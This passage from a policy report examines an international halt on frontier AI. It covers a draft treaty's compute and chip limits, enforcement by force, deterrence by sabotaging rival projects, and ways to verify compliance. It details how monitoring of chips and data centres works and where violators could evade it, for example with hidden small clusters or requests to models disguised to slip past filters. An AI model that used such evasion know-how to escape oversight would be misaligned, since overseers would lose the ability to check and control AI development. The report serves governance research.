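The draft limits training runs by the total number of operations they use.

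| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on an existing model | Banned |

Some developers have already trained models with more computation than the upper limit allows. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and 50 to 100 models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not retrain them on a large scale. The team chose a low limit because nobody can predict at what size a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods will make models of any given size more capable.

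The chip rule is even stricter. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Countries would have 120 days to find and declare them all. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work. The draft sets the limit at 16 because that many chips would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. But a hundred such groups working together could reach 10²⁴ in a week, so the draft also bans research on training methods that spread the work across many sites.

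Other banned research includes work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and the design of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research but see no way to avoid it, because steady progress would eventually make dangerous AI possible on consumer computers. A single breakthrough could also undermine the limits with little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2.

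They think the bans could be enforced because few people can do this work. They estimate that the top companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They admit that a handful of people exploring a different approach on ordinary hardware would be hard to notice. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is a precedent in American law. It makes some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private industry, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.

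The draft lets people run existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially. Scher and colleagues warned that if developers trained models that could, governments would also have to control how people used them, which would require much more invasive measures. Agents at the leading companies now do a good deal of AI research, so a treaty based on this draft would have to restrict the use of some existing models too. It could do little about open-weight models running on the small groups of chips it leaves unmonitored.

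### States that refuse to join

The draft includes incentives to join, with force as a later resort. Members could buy AI chips and keep running them under supervision. Non-members would normally get neither chips nor the machines to make them, though they might still rent monitored chips abroad. The whole council would have to approve sales of manufacturing equipment between members, because a country could otherwise join, build a chip industry and leave.

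A country that left the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large groups of chips. These terms are meant to prevent a withdrawal like North Korea's from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues also mention switches that would let the US and China permanently shut down each other's chips, but they left these out of the agreement's text.

If a state carried on anyway, members would usually start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Any member that did so would have to state its purpose publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not annex territory. The other members would agree not to retaliate. Members could use these powers against former members and countries that had never joined.

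A halt effectively covers any hold-out that others can reliably stop. As precedents for stopping one, the draft cites the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998, but neither country had nuclear weapons. A nuclear-armed hold-out such as Russia or India would be much harder to threaten, and neither the US nor China could safely bomb the other for cheating. Force could therefore work only against weaker states, and the draft needs the consent of every major military power.

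### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Others would rely on threats from the start. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence unopposed, because the rival might lose control of it and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Each power would therefore sabotage any rival project that seemed close to succeeding, and none would make a serious attempt because each would expect the same in return. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the cold war's mutual assured destruction.

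Sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so the developer might never know. A state could then launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and eventually use missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues think defence is impractical, since an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders. To prevent accidents, they want governments to make clear in advance what would provoke each kind of attack, and to build data centres far from cities.

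They prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities a moratorium would forbid, and because nobody could verify compliance. Deterrence doesn't need a treaty, but rivals would still have to identify the right projects. A company that only wanted to sell better coding agents wouldn't look like it was seeking world domination. Rivals would have to decide how much automation to tolerate, and a mistake could mean attacking an ordinary business or acting too late.

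*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), another MIRI report, points out that deterrence is stable only if each side can see the other's projects well enough and can sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other sabotage, only missiles would remain, making the standoff dangerously unstable. Better security, which companies need to prevent theft, would therefore weaken this kind of deterrence.

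*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) offers a more formal comparison with nuclear weapons. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of acting. A first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

With D = 100 and I = 1, winning must be worth at least 102 if π is 50% and 910 if π is 10%. Fear of retaliation therefore makes waiting safe for both sides. But a country that loses the race to advanced AI can't retaliate afterwards, so waiting doesn't protect it. This is a strong argument against relying on punishment after the event. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to act beforehand, but much then depends on acting in time, because rivals can no longer deter a project that has finished in secret.

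Judging the right time would be hard. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that governments can't count AI capabilities as they count missiles, so two rivals may disagree about who is ahead. A country may also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers have compromised its systems. Both problems make miscalculation more likely.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the standoff to delay superintelligence and push governments towards inspections, since a government that can inspect a data centre has less reason to attack it. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, so on their view threats lead to an agreement with wide coverage but do not replace it.

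### Preparing without slowing down

The Institute for Progress argued in August 2026 for making a slowdown possible without starting one. In its view, the evidence for rapid automation is good, but the evidence about the resulting risks is much weaker. It also fears that a government without a plan would respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on data centres.

The institute's report makes 23 recommendations, including a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models. The office would draft the risk thresholds for the institute's conditional form of pacing. The report also proposes gathering better intelligence on Chinese AI and using the existing US–China dialogue to prepare for joint checks.

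The institute chose measures that would be worthwhile even if the danger proves small. It ruled out any that would systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, which excludes almost every unilateral halt. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the report, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are still not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. By some optimistic counts, they add, barely 50 people in the world work on verifying how AI chips are used. They warn that unless verification technology improves, pacing "could become a euphemism for pausing", because governments would have no way to check a more limited agreement.

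These preparations would make wider coverage possible later and require little now, but it is hard to decide when to use them. Scher and colleagues object to waiting because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and a halt has to begin before anyone trains such a model. While governments wait, chips also keep spreading, and some governments may build secret data centres. The institute says that a sudden acceleration could come with little warning. Its plan is therefore sensible if there is a recognisable period between the first clear danger signs and the threshold, but otherwise too slow.

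### War, power and stagnation

A treaty that permits air strikes on data centres could start a war. Scher and colleagues reply that an explicit threat makes strikes less likely to be needed, because states will know what to expect. Continuing AI development also risks war, since governments that fear a decisive American advantage in AI may be tempted to attack first, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) also warns. An agreement between the US and China would remove much of that fear between the two most dangerous opponents, but could lead to conflict with weaker hold-outs. Accepting that risk looks reasonable if both countries join willingly, but much less so if one of them has to be forced.

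Enforcement would also concentrate power. Governments would track researchers, decide which methods they could use and know where nearly every large group of AI chips was. Two countries, one of them a dictatorship, would hold vetoes over everyone else. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse the system, but they think the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence if it obeyed anyone. They suggest narrow legal powers, openness and shared control as safeguards. Their comparison is convincing if superintelligence is close, but if it is decades away or impossible, people would live under the surveillance for little benefit.

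Others fear that a halt would never end. The draft treaty has no expiry date, and since the council acts only by consensus, either the US or China could refuse to relax it. The Institute for Progress says more advanced AI could bring benefits such as faster economic growth and new cures, and a long halt would postpone many of them. Scher and colleagues reply that existing AI and specialised research would remain available, and that members would review the treaty every three years. Members would lift the restrictions after safety researchers had several years of success and experts agreed their methods worked. But the draft leaves the exact conditions open, so a country that benefited from the halt could keep asking for more proof.

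A five-year halt would have much smaller downsides than a longer one. Scher and colleagues think it might reduce the risk substantially, though they doubt it would be enough. It would also be easier to maintain because, by the earlier figures, it would need 94% coverage, compared with 99% for a 30-year halt. Critics who believe no worldwide halt could hold have little reason to fear a permanent one, although even a halt that eventually failed could delay useful medicines by years.

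## How compliance could be checked

A developer that signs a halt and secretly carries on counts towards coverage on paper but still adds its full share of the risk. Checking also matters when one country halts alone, because a rival has a reason to follow only if it believes the halt is real. In both cases the checks have to be quick. A halt survives an attempt to cheat if

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

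where breakout time is how long a violator would need, from starting to cheat, to reach the capability that the halt is meant to prevent. Proof that comes later is no use for this purpose. Pasechnik's defection exposed the Soviet germ weapons programme, but only 15 years after Biopreparat began.

### A breakout example

Nobody knows how much compute an intelligence explosion requires, so a large existing model, xAI's Grok 4, serves here as a stand-in. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If an H100-class chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that training run would take about four years on 10,000 chips, or about 145 days on 100,000. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third, the times would fall to about 16 months and 48 days. The figures in MIRI's draft treaty imply chips about two and a half times as fast, which would cut all these times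 by about 60%.

Suppose, using invented percentages, that inspectors have a 5% chance each month of finding the smaller cluster and a 20% chance of finding the larger one, and that governments need a month to stop a cluster after it is found.

| Chips | Length of the run | Stopped in time | Length after a threefold efficiency gain | Stopped in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 years | 91% | 16 months | 53% |
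| 100,000 | 145 days | 57% | 48 days | 12% |

The larger cluster is four times as likely to be detected in any given month, but it finishes ten times sooner, so its owner is less likely to be stopped in time. If governments had agreed beforehand what to do and could act within a week, the 12% would rise to 26%.

The example measures time from the start of training. A violator that first had to collect chips and build a secret data centre would give inspectors more time. One that started from a stolen or open-weight model could skip much of the training, and a company that already owned a large, declared data centre would only have to change what its chips were doing. Checks at known sites therefore have to work within days or weeks, but the search for new sites can be slower.

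### How proposals for checking developed

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system that much of the later work builds on. Software built into each specialised chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, ask for the record that explained each snapshot, and help to confirm that repeating the training would produce those weights. A snapshot that no record explained would point to a hidden run. Governments would also track new chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile chips that inspectors never sampled.

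Random sampling works well against large violations. If one chip in a hundred took part in a forbidden run, an inspector who checked 300 chips would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If one in 10,000 took part, the chance would be about 3%. Shavit accepted that small runs would escape detection. Companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features, and governments might not be able to find them all.

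*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that developers describe their computing accurately, that the rules allow what they describe, that their known data centres do no other computing, and that they have no hidden ones. A clever violator will choose the route least likely to expose it, so if the search for hidden sites succeeds 30% of the time and every other check succeeds 95% of the time, the whole system catches that violator only about 30% of the time.

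The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) the same month. It analysed several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, to make its conclusions more robust. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, later compared eight sets of proposals, including those from both studies. They found that most of the proposed methods were slight variants of one another, and that the proposals focused more on controlling known chips than on finding hidden ones.

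### Chip records, satellites and power use

Production records are the obvious place to start, because so few companies make advanced chips. A registry could follow each new chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and record who owns it and where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is technically feasible today, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They leave aside legal and commercial obstacles. Present records fall far short of this, as the large number of smuggled chips shows.

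Chips already in use are harder to track. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips it counts to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but might still leave around a million unaccounted for. A single violator with a million H100-class chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in about two weeks. The unaccounted-for chips probably belong to many different owners, but investigators couldn't prove that from the records. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch AI has identified the sites of only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for the largest data centres.

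Analysts can find large data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of its size. In one test, a program that searched such images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four smaller ones.

| H100-class chips | Time for the Grok 4 run | What an observer would see if nobody hid the site |
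|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 days | A very large power supply and cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 4 years | Cooling plant that is unusual for the size of the building |
| 1,000 | 40 years | Equipment like that of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 400 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Electricity records also become less useful as sites shrink. A data centre uses power at a steady rate around the clock, but so do refrigerated buildings and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use about as much power as 100 chips do. Inspectors would also need the electricity company's cooperation, whereas a government can photograph another country from space without its permission.

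Governments could use satellites now, and could use power records wherever they had access to them. But these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if someone were actively hiding a site, inspectors could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though a site at the upper end would be difficult to conceal. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may do better.

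The smallest site that analysts can spot in satellite images stays roughly the same size, while the site a violator needs keeps shrinking as training becomes more efficient. If training became three times as efficient each year, then after three years 10,000 chips could do the equivalent of the Grok 4 run in 54 days. A ban on large training runs would then have to cover sites that satellites may miss.

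### What known chips are doing

Inspectors could visit known data centres without new technology. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. An inspector can count chips and confirm that they are switched off, but can't tell by looking at running chips whether they are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A complete shutdown, though the most expensive kind of halt, is therefore the easiest to check at a known site.

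Checking a halt that left existing models in use would require evidence from the chips or from devices attached to them. Chips could sign records of what they had run, in a form that the owner could not alter. It would be difficult to make them secure enough to resist a government. Baker and colleagues note that in 2024 Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Flaws in the hardware usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

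Separate devices avoid part of this problem, because engineers could add them to existing data centres and design them purely for security. Some would record samples of the data passing between chips, and others would measure power use or heat. An independent computer could then repeat randomly chosen parts of the declared work to see whether the results matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of how a cluster has been used. Inspectors would still have to judge from that evidence whether the rules allowed the work, and would need other methods to find undeclared chips.

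Measurements of power use are also imprecise. If inspectors can account for the work of a million chips to within 5%, the error is equal to 50,000 chips, enough to complete the Grok 4 run in less than ten months. Inspectors could reduce the error by putting a sensor on every chip instead of every rack, but that would require making and installing millions of devices.

None of these technologies is mature. Baker and colleagues expect that violators could get round both built-in and attached devices until engineers make substantial progress. The Institute for Progress wants teams to test the devices on small clusters under mock agreements, with prizes for those who cheat undetected. It also proposes building a pilot data centre to show that the parts work together at an acceptable cost. Until someone runs such trials, a design that looks sound on paper is weak evidence that a device would withstand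 a hostile government.

### Evaluators, whistleblowers and spies

People inside a company can notice things that no sensor records, such as a plan to restart a forbidden project. In September, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies to check whether each company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. According to Amodei, by November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and the White House and leading AI companies had advocated similar steps in an accord.

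Embedded evaluators are probably the best available check on a halt by one willing company. They could attend meetings, read research plans and see small experiments. But the company has to admit them, and it can limit what they see and publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's review showed. They also can't search for a project outside the company. The Chinese government might give little weight to assurances from an American nonprofit, and the US government would be reluctant to let Chinese evaluators into OpenAI.

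Whistleblowers could report violations at companies that don't let evaluators in. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation within a year, there would be a 95% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%. A government that chose loyal staff and watched them closely could make both chances much lower, and as AI takes over research, secret projects will need fewer people.

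Rewards and protection might make people more likely to report violations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that the US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. The paper also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

Intelligence agencies can check compliance without the target's consent by intercepting communications, recruiting informants or following payments for chips. The Institute for Progress expects them to play a large part if governments reach an agreement before better technology is ready. Agencies can begin at once, but outsiders cannot measure how often they would succeed. A country would also find it hard to prove a violation to others without revealing how it knew.

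### Small experiments and permitted chips

A new training run on 100,000 chips is the easiest violation to detect because it needs a large site, a lot of electricity and usually a large staff. Research on better algorithms may need none of these. A study cited by Scher found that developers had used fewer than eight H100s, or around 10²¹ operations, for about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight chips would do that much work in less than four days at the speed assumed earlier. Scher calls this amount of compute "effectively undetectable", and eight chips is below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty.

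Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a violator would eventually want to test them on more chips. Scher proposes that inspectors review the training code used on monitored clusters and look for methods that were unknown when the halt began. This could stop a secret team from using the world's largest data centres to exploit its discoveries, but it wouldn't stop a team that also had a secret data centre.

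The law could reduce small-scale research even where inspectors can't see it. Scher guesses that if governments made it a crime, total effort on frontier research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level. At 10%, an efficiency gain that now takes a year would take ten years if progress slowed in proportion to effort, or about three if progress depended only on the square root of effort. A ban that nobody can verify may therefore still lengthen breakout times, mostly by deterring people who fear prosecution. It would do much less to stop a government that was secretly sponsoring the research.

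If existing models stay in use, a customer or the company itself could use them for AI research on permitted chips, asking them to design experiments and write the code. Automatic filters could check requests and answers for forbidden research, much as companies already check for other misuse. But much of this research would be ordinary programming, and users could disguise the rest. For example, a request to make code run faster might come from a bank or from someone building a better AI.

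Inspectors could instead allow chips to run only approved models. They would then have to show that an approved model cannot do useful AI research, which no current test can prove. They would also have to monitor nearly all chips, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. A violator with unmonitored chips and a downloaded open-weight model would evade both kinds of control.

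### False alarms and secrets

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose inspectors screen 20,000 data centres, of which five contain forbidden projects, and the test catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites. It will produce about 200 false alarms and four or five real ones, so about 2% of the alarms will be genuine. If 20 teams each needed a week per site, they would take about ten weeks to investigate every alarm, longer than the 48-day breakout in the earlier example.

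Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to an unclear finding in stages, first asking for an explanation, then investigating, then demanding more intrusive checks. Each stage uses up breakout time. Inspectors could also order a temporary stop at the suspect cluster, which would prevent further progress toward breakout there but interrupt service for innocent customers. After repeated false alarms, a government might suspect its rival of using the system to disrupt its economy.

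Inspections could also expose secrets. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that a method suitable for road traffic statistics might be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. An AI company has to protect its weights, its training methods and its customers' data. Poor security would undermine the halt, because if an inspector stole the weights, a rival could start from the stolen model and break out sooner.

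The proposed solution is to let a lot of information into a sealed system and very little out. In one version, the inspectors would supply and run the computers that check a company's work, while the company would control everything leaving the room. The inspectors would learn only whether the work passed. In another, a trusted AI system would examine the secret material, answer one agreed question and then wipe its memory. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argues that such new tools could make rules credible without forcing states or companies to reveal their secrets.

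These ideas could in principle let inspectors check compliance without learning trade secrets. In practice, each side would worry that the other had hidden a spying or sabotage function in the monitoring equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple designs, supervise the manufacture and take apart a random sample of the devices. Military computing would be even harder to check, since some governments might refuse to allow any foreign device at military sites. They might at least disclose where the sites are, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their nuclear weapon bases.

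### Which halts could be checked

| What the halt forbids | Could inspectors check it? | What they would need |
|---|---|---|
| Any use of large, known AI data centres | Now | Inspectors on site and confirmation that the power is off |
| Making or delivering new AI chips outside a registry | Now for large quantities, if the main producing countries cooperate | Production records and factory inspections |
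| Large training runs, while existing models stay in use | After known development work | Tested monitoring devices and secure ways to examine the results |
| AI research on monitored chips | Perhaps in part, after further development | Reliable filters, code review and nearly complete coverage of chips |
| Every hidden site with tens of thousands of chips | Not with confidence | Better detection methods, or informants |
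| Small-scale algorithm research, or AI research on unmonitored chips | By no known means | – |

A national government can more easily enforce a halt on its own companies. The Institute for Progress thinks domestic enforcement may already be feasible through the threat of legal action, without new verification technology. A unilateral halt could therefore bind American companies before anyone had a reliable way to prove their compliance to the Chinese government.

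If an international halt began now, the countries involved would have to either switch off far more computing than necessary or accept weak evidence about how the computers left running are used. They could begin with a short shutdown of the largest clusters and bring machines back into service as monitoring devices passed their tests. That would be very expensive for companies that earn their income by running models. Small-scale research would also continue, so the longer the halt lasted, the smaller the sites that inspectors would have to find.
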